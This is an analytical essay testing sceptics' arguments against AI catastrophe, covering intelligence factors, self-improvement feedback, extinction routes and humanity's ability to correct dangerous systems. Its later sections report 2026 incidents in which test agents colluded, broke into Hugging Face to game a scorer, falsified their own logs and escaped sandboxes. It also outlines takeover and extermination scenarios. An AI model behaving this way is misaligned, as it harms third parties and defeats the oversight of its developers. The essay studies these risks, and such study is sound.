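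(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

A single factor explains 20 per cent of the variance in scores on five unrelated tests, and 60 per cent if the tests all correlate at 0.5. For people, the share is usually between 40 and 60 per cent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found 90 per cent for 19 language models on five tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. The share was lower in larger samples. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75 per cent for 156 models on ten tests, and *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found about 66 per cent for 591 models.

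*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors instead of one: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. But according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), comprehension correlates at 0.43 with language modelling and at 0.51 with reasoning, so a model that understands text well also tends to reason well.

Alexander is therefore right that a model's ability in one area predicts its ability in others, at least where tests exist. But a common score need not reflect a single ability. *contra alexander on the bitter lesson and iq*, an earlier reply to Alexander on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical "football quotient" that gives each footballer one number. It would be a fairly good guide to who plays football well, and might even be one for basketball, but two players with the same quotient could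 have quite different skills.

The passage of time can also create a correlation. Among children between four and fourteen, the taller ones know more words, because height and vocabulary both increase with age. Krakauer points out that early language models are bad at everything and later ones good at everything, which inflates the correlations in the same way. To reduce this effect, he compared models of roughly the same age on four tests. The share was 92 per cent for eight models from the year after March 2023, but only 64 per cent for four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release models specialised in reasoning. He acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a decline. If more data confirm it, models have been growing more specialised even as their average scores rose.

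*Infinite midwit*, an essay on the blog Experimental History, argues that the general factor of intelligence is an artefact of testing. Psychologists keep finding the same factor because every intelligence test consists of questions with clear answers. "How do I live a good life?" has no clear answer, and neither do many of the questions that powerful people face, such as whom to trust and when to compromise.

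Alexander also appealed to a parody, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), which was published on April Fools' Day and gave seven arguments that no machine can ever be larger than a human being. One is that "human-level largeness" has no meaning, because it could refer to height, volume, weight or "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height", and any machine will exceed people on some of these measures and fall short on others. The paper concedes in a footnote that lamp posts are already larger than people in a narrow sense. A word that is vague in borderline cases can still be clear in extreme ones. As Alexander comments, a cruise ship is bigger than a person, and nobody needs to specify the measure.

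The parody is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence makes no sense because intelligence has many dimensions. But it does not show that future AI will exceed people in every dimension, as a cruise ship does, rather than in only some, as a lamp post does. The correlations are some evidence that it will, though they can't show how AI compares with people on abilities that nobody has tested. Even an AI that exceeded people in every dimension could remain under human control, just as a captain of ordinary size steers a cruise ship.

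A machine might not need to be better than people at everything to gain decisive power. *Superintelligence is already here, today*, an essay on the economics blog Noahpinion, observes that chimpanzees have better working memory than people and that rabbits are better at telling sounds apart. People took over the planet anyway. If AI's abilities are similarly uneven, a list of tasks it does badly is weak support for the sceptics' case, unless gaining or keeping power depends on those tasks.

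### What thinking cannot supply

Pinker also claims that knowledge of the world requires observation and experiment, and none of these correlations bears on that claim. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) develops it with the history of flight. In 1903 Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers'. His aircraft was stable in theory, but it crashed. The Wrights kept correcting their designs and flew. The article argues that AI has advanced most in programming, mathematics and weather forecasting because these fields have plenty of data and errors show up quickly. OpenAI says its models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, in 88 hours, whereas a cancer treatment takes years to test, however clever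 its inventor.

Intelligence can still make up for some missing data. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, which other astronomers had known about for years, to infer that there was another planet and calculate its position. Observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that position on the first night they looked. A superintelligence would presumably make such inferences often, and would need fewer experiments than people do. But it would still need good information about viruses to calculate how a new one spreads through a city, and good information about a particular general to predict their reaction to an ultimatum.

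An advanced AI would also inherit a great deal of knowledge. *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022), a post on the blog New Savanna, shares Pinker's dislike of treating intelligence as an "undefined superpower" but recalls Mark Twain's novel about an American engineer who wakes up at King Arthur's court and uses what he knows to convince everyone that he is a great magician. The engineer is no cleverer than a sixth-century knight, but he benefits from observations other people have made since then. An AI trained on the whole of science would start with far more knowledge than he had. To surprise people today as he surprised the court, it would have to discover things they don't already know, which would require observations of its own, at least outside mathematics.

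Even a correct design still has to be built. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described advanced AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and The Korea Times replies that the United States assembled something similar at Los Alamos to design the atomic bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein calculated that Los Alamos accounted for about 4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion. Plants in Tennessee and Washington that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 per cent. Robert Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that the bomb could not have been made without the scientists, but that they could not have made it alone.

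The scientists did not need to build the plants themselves, though. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt about atomic weapons. The letter helped start the programme that eventually paid for everything else. Szilard had no money or political power, but he had an idea that powerful people found important and a famous friend whom they trusted.

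*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, also argues that intelligence and power are different things. Defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals would make the presidents of the United States, China and Russia the most intelligent people alive. If intelligence is instead skill with abstract ideas, the most intelligent people often have no power. Richard Trevithick, for example, invented the high-pressure steam engine but died poor. The essay attributes power mostly to authority and trust, which get large numbers of people to cooperate. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate, and AI systems do not gain this kind of authority by becoming very good at programming.

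This is a strong objection to the idea that a single machine could outwit the world from a laboratory. But the same essay points out that Britain, a country with many inventors like Trevithick, built an empire, and it predicts that companies run by AI will outcompete human ones by ordinary commercial means. A reader comments that a single AI is already a collective, since it can copy itself and share what it has learned. The copies would still need customers, bank accounts and permission to operate. People can refuse these, but it is doubtful that they will if the service is cheap and good.

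### Improvement that feeds on itself

The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that machines might overcome such limits through an intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a better one. If this happened within months, people might face a system far more intelligent than they are before they had time to study it.

Whether successive improvements grow or shrink depends on how much each one contributes to the next. Suppose the first round of research makes AI systems 10 per cent better. If every 1 per cent of improvement brings another 0.5 per cent in the next round, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and they soon become too small to matter. If every 1 per cent brings another 1.2 per cent, each gain is larger than the one before.

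| What 1% of improvement brings in the next round | Gain in the tenth round | Total ability after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.02% | 1.2 times the original |
| 1% | 10% | 2.6 times |
| 1.2% | 52% | 9.5 times |

People and new computers also improve AI, which these figures leave out. If *r* is the figure in the first column and is below one, the feedback loop multiplies the effect of this outside contribution by roughly 1/(1 − *r*). An *r* of 0.5 doubles the pace of progress, and an *r* of 0.9 makes it ten times as fast. Improvement still slows down if the outside contribution does, whereas with *r* above one it keeps speeding up even with no outside contribution.

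François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC puzzles, argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that AI systems improving themselves would not lead to runaway growth in intelligence. He thinks a mind's abilities depend on its surroundings. A human who grew up without society would not achieve much more than other apes, because most of what people can do comes from language, books, tools and institutions. A better brain improves only one part of this system, and the other parts then limit what it can achieve. Chollet also observed that science already improves itself, since scientists use computers and instruments that earlier science made possible. The number of scientists has grown exponentially, but he judged that scientific progress has been roughly linear.

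Chollet's claim about science is hard to check because there is no unit for measuring scientific progress. Human scientists also take more than twenty years to raise and educate, while a company can copy a program in minutes. Surroundings alone don't explain ability, since a chimpanzee in a library would not learn to read. Chollet gives better reasons to believe that there will be bottlenecks than to judge how much they will limit progress.

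The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that an intelligence explosion requires intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate for a long time, and that nobody has provided the strong evidence such an extraordinary claim needs. He gives several reasons to doubt it. Good ideas usually become harder to find, because researchers discover the easy ones first. A process can go no faster than its slowest essential step. Computers need resources and run into physical limits. Finally, an exponential increase in computing power often produces only a steady increase in performance, as it did in chess.

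Computer chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find. The Korea Times cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Whether this rules out an intelligence explosion also depends on how much the chips improved. Their density doubled about twenty times in the roughly four decades the finding covers, an increase by a factor of about a million. If the chips themselves had been able to do the research, and had done more of it in proportion to their density, the supply of research would have grown much faster than the difficulty.

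So the crucial question is how much research a better AI adds, which depends on everything else that research requires. Ajeya Cotra estimated that a roughly tenfold gain in researchers' productivity at Anthropic only doubled the pace of progress. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback loops in AI development were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves.

METR's later finding that capabilities at Anthropic were improving almost twice as fast as before does not contradict this. In the simple model above, a loop of about 0.5 would double the pace. The model is far too crude to measure the real loop, but it shows that faster progress alone does not prove an explosion has begun. A loop below one is still only moderately reassuring, because a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 would make AI progress much faster before it became self-sustaining. Developers are trying to cause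 such a rise by giving AI a larger share of the research.

Thorstad's argument is therefore persuasive against the view that human-level AI would naturally lead to an intelligence explosion. It does not rule out a shorter burst of improvement that ends at a physical limit, and nobody knows how far above human ability that limit lies.

### The problem of the survivors

Pinker returned to the subject in an essay on 23 November 2026, which opens with one of the endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped write. In that ending, an AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and after a few months it finds the remaining people a nuisance. It infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones then kill the few survivors in bunkers and submarines.

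People are hard to exterminate, and the drones would address that difficulty. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined it in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. For nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate), they used published research and specialists' knowledge to work out what it would take to kill everybody and how AI might help.

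The researchers judged that even if all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads exploded, the blasts, the fallout and the cooling caused by smoke would probably not kill everyone, because people are too numerous and too widely scattered. Pathogens are more dangerous. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave about 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand in one place might be enough to rebuild the population. An AI might come closer to killing everyone by combining several diseases, but it would also have to reach communities that had cut themselves off.

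Geoengineering was the least expected of the threats. Ordinary global warming would probably leave some regions habitable, even if only near the poles. But some industrial gases trap thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for centuries or longer. Vermeer later wrote that a few hundred million tonnes of them could leave people nowhere to live. Industry produces more plastic than that each year, so making that much gas is physically conceivable, but somebody would have to do it without the rest of the world stopping them.

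The RAND researchers concluded that in all of these scenarios an AI would have to aim at extinction, gain control of important physical systems, get people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep itself running after humans had died out. They expected the preparations to be very difficult and to take long enough for people to respond. They could not show that AI would definitely be able to cause extinction, but they could not rule it out.

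The study is valuable because it examines specific tasks instead of appealing to superintelligence in general, and it finds those tasks hard. But sceptics who cite it as proof of safety go beyond its conclusions. A scenario can be likely enough to worry about without being conclusive, and specialists can examine only the methods they have thought of. The requirement that the AI aim at extinction is also disputable, since Bostrom's paperclip machine would kill everyone without aiming to.

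### From invention to use

*AI as Normal Technology* describes a less extreme obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of new AI methods from their application and diffusion, and argue that each happens at its own speed. A better language model is an invention. Application is turning it into a product that a hospital can rely on, and diffusion is the spread of such products as doctors, insurers and regulators change the way they work. A company can train a new model in months, but application and diffusion may take years or decades, so AI laboratories can make rapid progress while the rest of society changes slowly.

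Their historical model is electricity. American factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but most of the productivity gains came in the 1920s. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and arranged the building around the flow of work, which required new factories and workers with new habits.

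Safety concerns also slow the adoption of AI. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a program meant to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it on real patients, it missed about two-thirds of the cases and raised many false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that failures like this make organisations cautious about using AI where mistakes could do serious harm, and that regulation makes them more cautious still.

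In a follow-up guide in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor defended their view against critics who had pointed out that ChatGPT reached hundreds of millions of people faster than any earlier technology. They answered that access is not the same as use. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first models that reason before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users chose them on a typical day. But a company can shorten the delay between access and use. With GPT-5, OpenAI began to choose the model automatically, so users got reasoning without having to learn about it.

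The experience of 2026 mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, another essay on Noahpinion, remarks that AI has disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, an 87-year-old mathematical problem, while most people still commute to the same jobs. Productivity growth is decent but not amazing, and there are slightly more long-distance lorry drivers than a decade ago. One explanation the essay mentions is friction, such as slow institutions. The other is that intelligence itself has diminishing returns, so being far cleverer than people accomplishes only a little more.

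If returns to intelligence diminish, a superintelligence would be less powerful than people fear, even if nobody stood in its way. How much friction slows an AI depends on what the AI is doing. Clinical trials and regulatory approval delay a drug company's AI, but they don't delay someone making a poison. The slow spread of AI through hospitals and law firms therefore does little to protect people from a hostile system.

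Such a system also need not wait for most of the economy to adopt AI. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 needed only the access they had in one company's test. A few organizations with valuable connections, such as a cloud computing provider or a military command, might matter more than thousands of cautious firms. Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that these organizations have the most reason to be careful. But armies may also have the strongest reason to hurry, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis.

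### Electricity, chips and people

At present, an AI that got rid of people would lose the support it needs to run. Data centres need power stations, cooling and replacement parts. Their most advanced chips come mainly from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and ASML in turn buys parts from thousands of suppliers. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expect capital spending of roughly $760 billion this year, most of it for AI, according to The Korea Times. Millions of people, including miners, welders, drivers and repair workers, help build and maintain the computers this money buys, and without them the computers would eventually stop working.

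AI's dependence on human workers is a very good reason to doubt that it could exterminate humanity soon. It is a weaker reason to doubt that AI could control humanity, since a dictator also depends on farmers and electricians and still gives the orders. Dependence would give an AI a motive to keep people alive and working until it could replace them. In *AI 2027*, the AI keeps people working and attacks them only after its factories can run without them.

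*Superintelligence is already here, today* guesses that AI could already defeat people and take control of the Earth if three conditions ended its dependence on them. It would need permanent autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots, and automation of everything needed to produce more AI. Although this is only a guess, people can watch for the conditions. Companies are working on autonomy and memory for ordinary commercial reasons. Robots are further behind, and a fully automated chip industry is much further still, since it would have to include the mines and the suppliers' suppliers.

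Very capable AI might speed this up, because designing and controlling robots is partly a software problem. Car makers converted their factories to produce aircraft and tanks within a couple of years during the Second World War, so industry can change quickly when governments demand it. But those factories and the people who knew how to run them already existed.

### Disasters that need less power

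Most of these obstacles would make it harder for an AI to kill everyone or run the world without people, but much smaller abilities would be enough for a catastrophe. A nuclear war could kill billions of people and still not be an extinction in RAND's sense if hundreds of millions survived. An AI would need only a way to start such a war, either directly or by deceiving someone who could. It would not have to find people in bunkers, build robots or keep its own computers running afterwards.

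Sceptics can reply that this is still a great deal of power, and that governments guard it more carefully than anything else. That is true of launch codes, but less true of the electricity grids, water systems and hospitals that ordinary cyberattacks already disrupt. How much damage an AI could do there depends on details such as how many systems share the same weakness and how quickly engineers can restore them, which general arguments about intelligence don't settle.

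*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI systems might also gain power without taking it from anyone. Governments and companies have usually had to take some account of ordinary people because they need workers, soldiers, taxpayers and customers. If machines do the work and the fighting, that need weakens, and competition may push each organisation to give machines more decisions even if most people would prefer otherwise. People could then end up with little influence over their future even if no machine is hostile or exceptionally good at strategy.

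The limits on intelligence that Pinker describes offer little protection against people handing decisions to machines, because the machines would only have to be better value than the people they replace. Slow adoption offers more, since it gives people time to object, but it only delays the process. The sceptic's best reply is that people can stop handing over decisions when they dislike the results, as they have with other technologies. That becomes harder once an organisation has dismissed the staff who knew how to do the work.

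## Whether people would notice and correct dangerous systems

Many sceptics doubt premise 5 of the argument for catastrophe, that people will fail to stop or correct dangerous AI systems in time. Engineers made bridges, boilers and aircraft safe by testing them, studying failures and fixing faults, and these sceptics expect them to do the same with AI.

### Testing first and fixing later

Steven Pinker objects to the paperclip machine by appealing to how engineers work. He says nobody would put an untested system in charge of everything. He likes Stuart Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down, because they just call it building bridges, though Russell was describing how AI research ought to work. Swoboda and colleagues quote Pinker's advice, "don't build one", about a computer that is malevolent, all-powerful and impossible to switch off.

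Developers can follow this advice only if they can recognise the dangerous computer in advance. An engineer can calculate how much weight a bridge will bear before building it, but the developers of a language model discover much of what it can do by running it after training.

Yann LeCun expects AI to become safe gradually. In May 2024 he compared calls to control machines smarter than people to demanding in 1925 that we control aircraft that could carry hundreds of passengers across the ocean at nearly the speed of sound. Nobody could have made such aircraft safe before the jet engine existed. Engineers made them safe later through many small improvements, and LeCun thinks AI will develop the same way.

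Pinker expects engineers to find the faults in AI systems before anyone gets hurt. LeCun compares AI to aircraft, but manufacturers found many faults in aircraft after crashes, so he has to assume that people will survive the early failures of AI and learn from them.

### Checkpoints

Other sceptics argue that an AI catastrophe would require several steps, and that people could change their minds at each one. Blake Richards and his co-authors make this argument in the Noema essay on AI's existential risk. In Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction of it, a superintelligence may one day exist and have goals that conflict with human ones. But people would first have to build it, give up control of the energy and chips it runs on, automate the whole economy, let it have access to weapons, and then fail to switch it off. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether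 people wouldn't notice a computer trying to exterminate them and turn it off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk himself, though mainly from misuse.

The argument that people would notice and correct dangerous systems is more persuasive if the checkpoints are independent of each other. If there are five independent checkpoints, and people have an even chance of stopping the danger at each, it gets past all five only about 3 per cent of the time. If there is also a 10 per cent chance of something that defeats every checkpoint at once, such as a race between countries or a system that hides what it is doing, the danger gets through about 13 per cent of the time, and no number of extra checkpoints will bring this below 10 per cent.

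In reply, Swoboda and colleagues distinguish the checkpoints before a superintelligence exists from those after. They have little hope for the later ones, because a superintelligence would by definition plan and persuade better than people. They expect it to make money on the financial markets, win support with convincing messages, and hack into weapons systems. It could also keep copies of itself in many places, and become so embedded in power grids and banks that switching it off would do great damage.

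Some of this reasoning skips a step, because a machine that made money by trading would still depend on people for chips and power stations. But copying a program to another computer takes no factories, so the off switch is probably the weakest of the later checkpoints, although Schmidt's argument relies on it.

They find the earlier checkpoint more promising, but it works only if people recognise that a system would be dangerous before they build it, and all agree not to build it. Models have shown abilities that their developers did not predict, and researchers still understand little of what happens inside them. Companies that stand to profit also have a reason to play down the danger. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined the pause.

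This division leaves out an intermediate period when systems can misbehave seriously but are too weak to resist correction. A sceptic can reasonably hope that warnings will come during this period, and the incidents of 2026 are the first good evidence of how people respond to such warnings.

### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer resilience, a society's ability to limit damage and recover from it, to policies that rely on stopping people from building powerful AI. Governments can increase resilience by strengthening computer defences, collecting reports of AI failures and protecting whistleblowers. Narayanan and Kapoor compare attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands with nuclear non-proliferation, and argue that such a policy would need ever harsher enforcement as models get cheaper to train. It would also make the world dependent on a few companies, so one failure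 could affect everybody.

This approach has an advantage over the checkpoints, because nobody has to identify the dangerous model in advance. But repairs have to reach the people at risk. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's programmers had corrected the error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they did not release a new version at the time.

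Resilience also helps only if enough of society survives the harm to recover. Resilience conflicts less with restriction than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. If a developer gives software makers a model with new hacking abilities a few months before releasing it to everyone else, the temporary restriction makes society more resilient.

### What made flying safe

The case for learning from failure depends on four conditions:

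1. People can see the failures.
2. The early failures are small enough to survive.
3. Investigators can trace a failure to its cause.
4. Somebody corrects the cause, even if rivals gain from the delay.

Aviation meets the first condition because nobody can hide an airliner crash. It also meets the second, because a crash may kill hundreds of people but does not threaten the society that has to investigate it.

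In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air near Italy within three months. Finding the cause took ingenuity. Investigators put the body of another Comet in a tank and pumped water in and out to imitate the pressure of repeated flights, until the metal cracked from fatigue. Manufacturers then changed their designs.

The fourth condition has often not been met at first. After the first crash, the Comets went back into service before anyone had found the cause, and the second crash followed about two weeks later. Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry to compete with Airbus, and American regulators grounded it only after a second crash, by which time 346 people had died. Flying still became safe because each delay led to a limited number of deaths. LeCun's comparison therefore depends heavily on the second condition. If an early AI failure could be very large, people would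 need to correct AI faster than they corrected aircraft.

Lessons from the Comet remained useful for decades, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months, and the lessons of one may not apply to the next. Unlike a cracked fuselage, an AI system might also alter the evidence that investigators use.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had reduced their usual safeguards to measure what they could do. Some of the tasks were impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem mainly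 to have been trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them.

The timetable below combines dates from *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) with earlier events from *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* (Shivam).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents start leaving notes for one another during training |
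| Early July | OpenAI takes the affected service offline and rebuilds it |
| 8 July | Agents find another way to communicate |
| 11–13 July | The attack reaches its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in has affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
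| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

Schmidt was right that people would notice, but the first to notice worked for the victim, Hugging Face. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected the intrusion itself, "largely with AI of our own". Singal writes in *Will AI Kill You?* that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. The timeline is slightly more favorable to OpenAI, because its own tool did raise an alert, though only three days after the public announcement. OpenAI has admitted that earlier signals could have led it to respond sooner.

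The damage was limited. The intruders reached some internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence that they tampered with its public models. After investigating further, the company found that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently connected with tests of hacking ability, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

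There were other cases. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The Australian government began a forensic investigation after an OpenAI agent read non-public files and wrote others to an internal government server, according to YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026). In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026). A security incident may be trivial, so that number is a poor measure of harm.

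In May, METR published a report, based partly on information from the companies, that documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents had escaped from test environments or tried to hide what they had done, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These were the small early failures that LeCun's argument depends on, and they were not enough to prevent a larger one in July.

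### Careless people or uncontrolled agents

Sceptics blame poor human supervision for break-ins by AI systems. The Los Angeles Times column emphasises that OpenAI deliberately disabled safeguards that would have prevented the attack, and says that other break-ins apparently happened because managers left AI systems unattended. On this reading, people can control AI if they make the effort, and their failures to do so did no very serious harm.

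OpenAI's tests give this reading some support. CyberScoop reports that the models' tendency to break into computer systems could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions. The public was therefore using a much safer setup than the one that failed.

But OpenAI was testing its models, as Pinker would advise, and the test itself caused the damage. The failure happened at the stage when he expects people to find faults. Leaving the safeguards on would not have solved the problem, because a developer has to run a model without them to learn what it could do without them. Tests of dangerous abilities need strong containment, which becomes harder to provide as the abilities increase.

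The agents also left their assigned task knowingly, at least in the sense that they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote afterwards that, compared with the incidents six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that she was not sure there would be another warning before it was too late.

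Her percentage is an impression and hard to test. The agents were trying to score well on an exam, and learning how an examiner works is far from controlling an economy. Her worry about warnings is more specific, and further incidents did come to light in September. The damage in July stayed small largely because the agents had little use for anything else they found, which is alarming. Hugging Face's defences helped, but OpenAI did not know about the attack and so did nothing to limit it. If the same agents had needed something from a hospital's computers, the second condition might not have held.

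If the trouble was carelessness, as one of the two readings holds, it should largely disappear once companies start paying attention. In August, OpenAI promised to alert staff within 30 minutes of a problem and to pause the work automatically if the problem was not resolved. On 20 September, an agent in a training run again got out of its restricted environment and reached an outside chatbot. According to a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November, the company detected this within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for two more hours, until people intervened. No court has tested these claims. If they are true, OpenAI had cut the time it took to notice from about a week to a few minutes, but its automatic pause failed.

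### Finding the cause

The July investigation also shows how hard it can be to trace an AI failure to its cause. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, far more than three people could read in the six days they spent at OpenAI. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. Wijk said the model was "very credulous" about the attackers' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

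The attackers had also researched ways to alter the records of what they had done, because they expected the scorer to read them. Investigators found successful falsifications, all minor, in about 7 per cent of the records they checked. Air-accident investigators have to deal with damaged flight recorders, and occasionally with dishonest companies, but not with aircraft that falsify their own records.

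Investigators even disagree about the motive. Hugging Face's team believed the intruders wanted the test answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the intruders already had a way to produce the answers and wanted to know how the scorer would judge them. If the second account is right, hiding the answers better would not have helped. A similar fix had already proved insufficient in early July, when OpenAI rebuilt the service that the agents were misusing. This closed one route, but the agents found another within days because the repair had not changed their tendency to look for one.

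Much of this stems from investigators' limited access. OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation, which mostly covered a single week, and could remove non-public information from the report. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a LessWrong discussion of the findings, wanted AI investigators to have the access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air accidents. METR has asked for similar terms, including permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

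OpenAI has since started a pilot programme that gives several outside groups access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will look for signs that models sabotage their developers' work. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that Apollo may examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can still withhold material. This is considerably more access than AI companies allowed a year earlier, but the reviewers have less independence than air crash investigators, because airlines cannot choose which of their crashes are investigated.

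### Pauses and promises

The companies did respond. In August OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks, Axios reported. After the September escape it paused the training of its most capable models, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised scope in internal tests. Swoboda and colleagues had taken the industry's refusal to pause in 2023 as a sign that it would not act responsibly when the stakes were higher, so in this respect 2026 went better than they expected.

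The pauses were short, though. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, less than two weeks after the escape. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have exploited one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to The Straits Times. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra corrected something only if its successor stays within its instructions more reliably, and the length of the delay doesn't measure that.

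Anthropic's record shows how competition can discourage a developer from correcting dangerous systems. The company once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped this pledge, and under the new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor. It had a reason for the change, since a pause by the most careful developer may let a less careful one take the lead. But the fourth condition requires correction even when rivals gain from it, and the new policy makes an exception for that case.

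Still, Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. No incident prompted the delay, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Anthropic had been listed on the stock exchange for less than two weeks, so the decision is evidence that a company will accept some delay under commercial pressure. It is weaker evidence about what a company would do if it were falling behind.

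Amodei also asked Congress to consider requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. The rule would apply to competitors too, at least American ones, so it would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful. He still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have instead proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

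So far the federal government has relied mostly on promises. In September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. On 3 December the White House announced deadlines for carrying it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. These steps are useful, but the accord is voluntary and companies can miss the deadlines without breaking the law.

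Incident reporting is particularly weak. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, told The Indian Express that he could not be sure the July attack was unprecedented, because companies report such incidents voluntarily. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, but had made only 27 cases public. Most of the losses of control may have done no damage. OpenAI denies neglecting safety and says that every large developer faces the same risks. Even if that is true, the public cannot see most of the failures that LeCun expects people to learn from. OpenAI had, however, informed more than 100 outside organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents by November.

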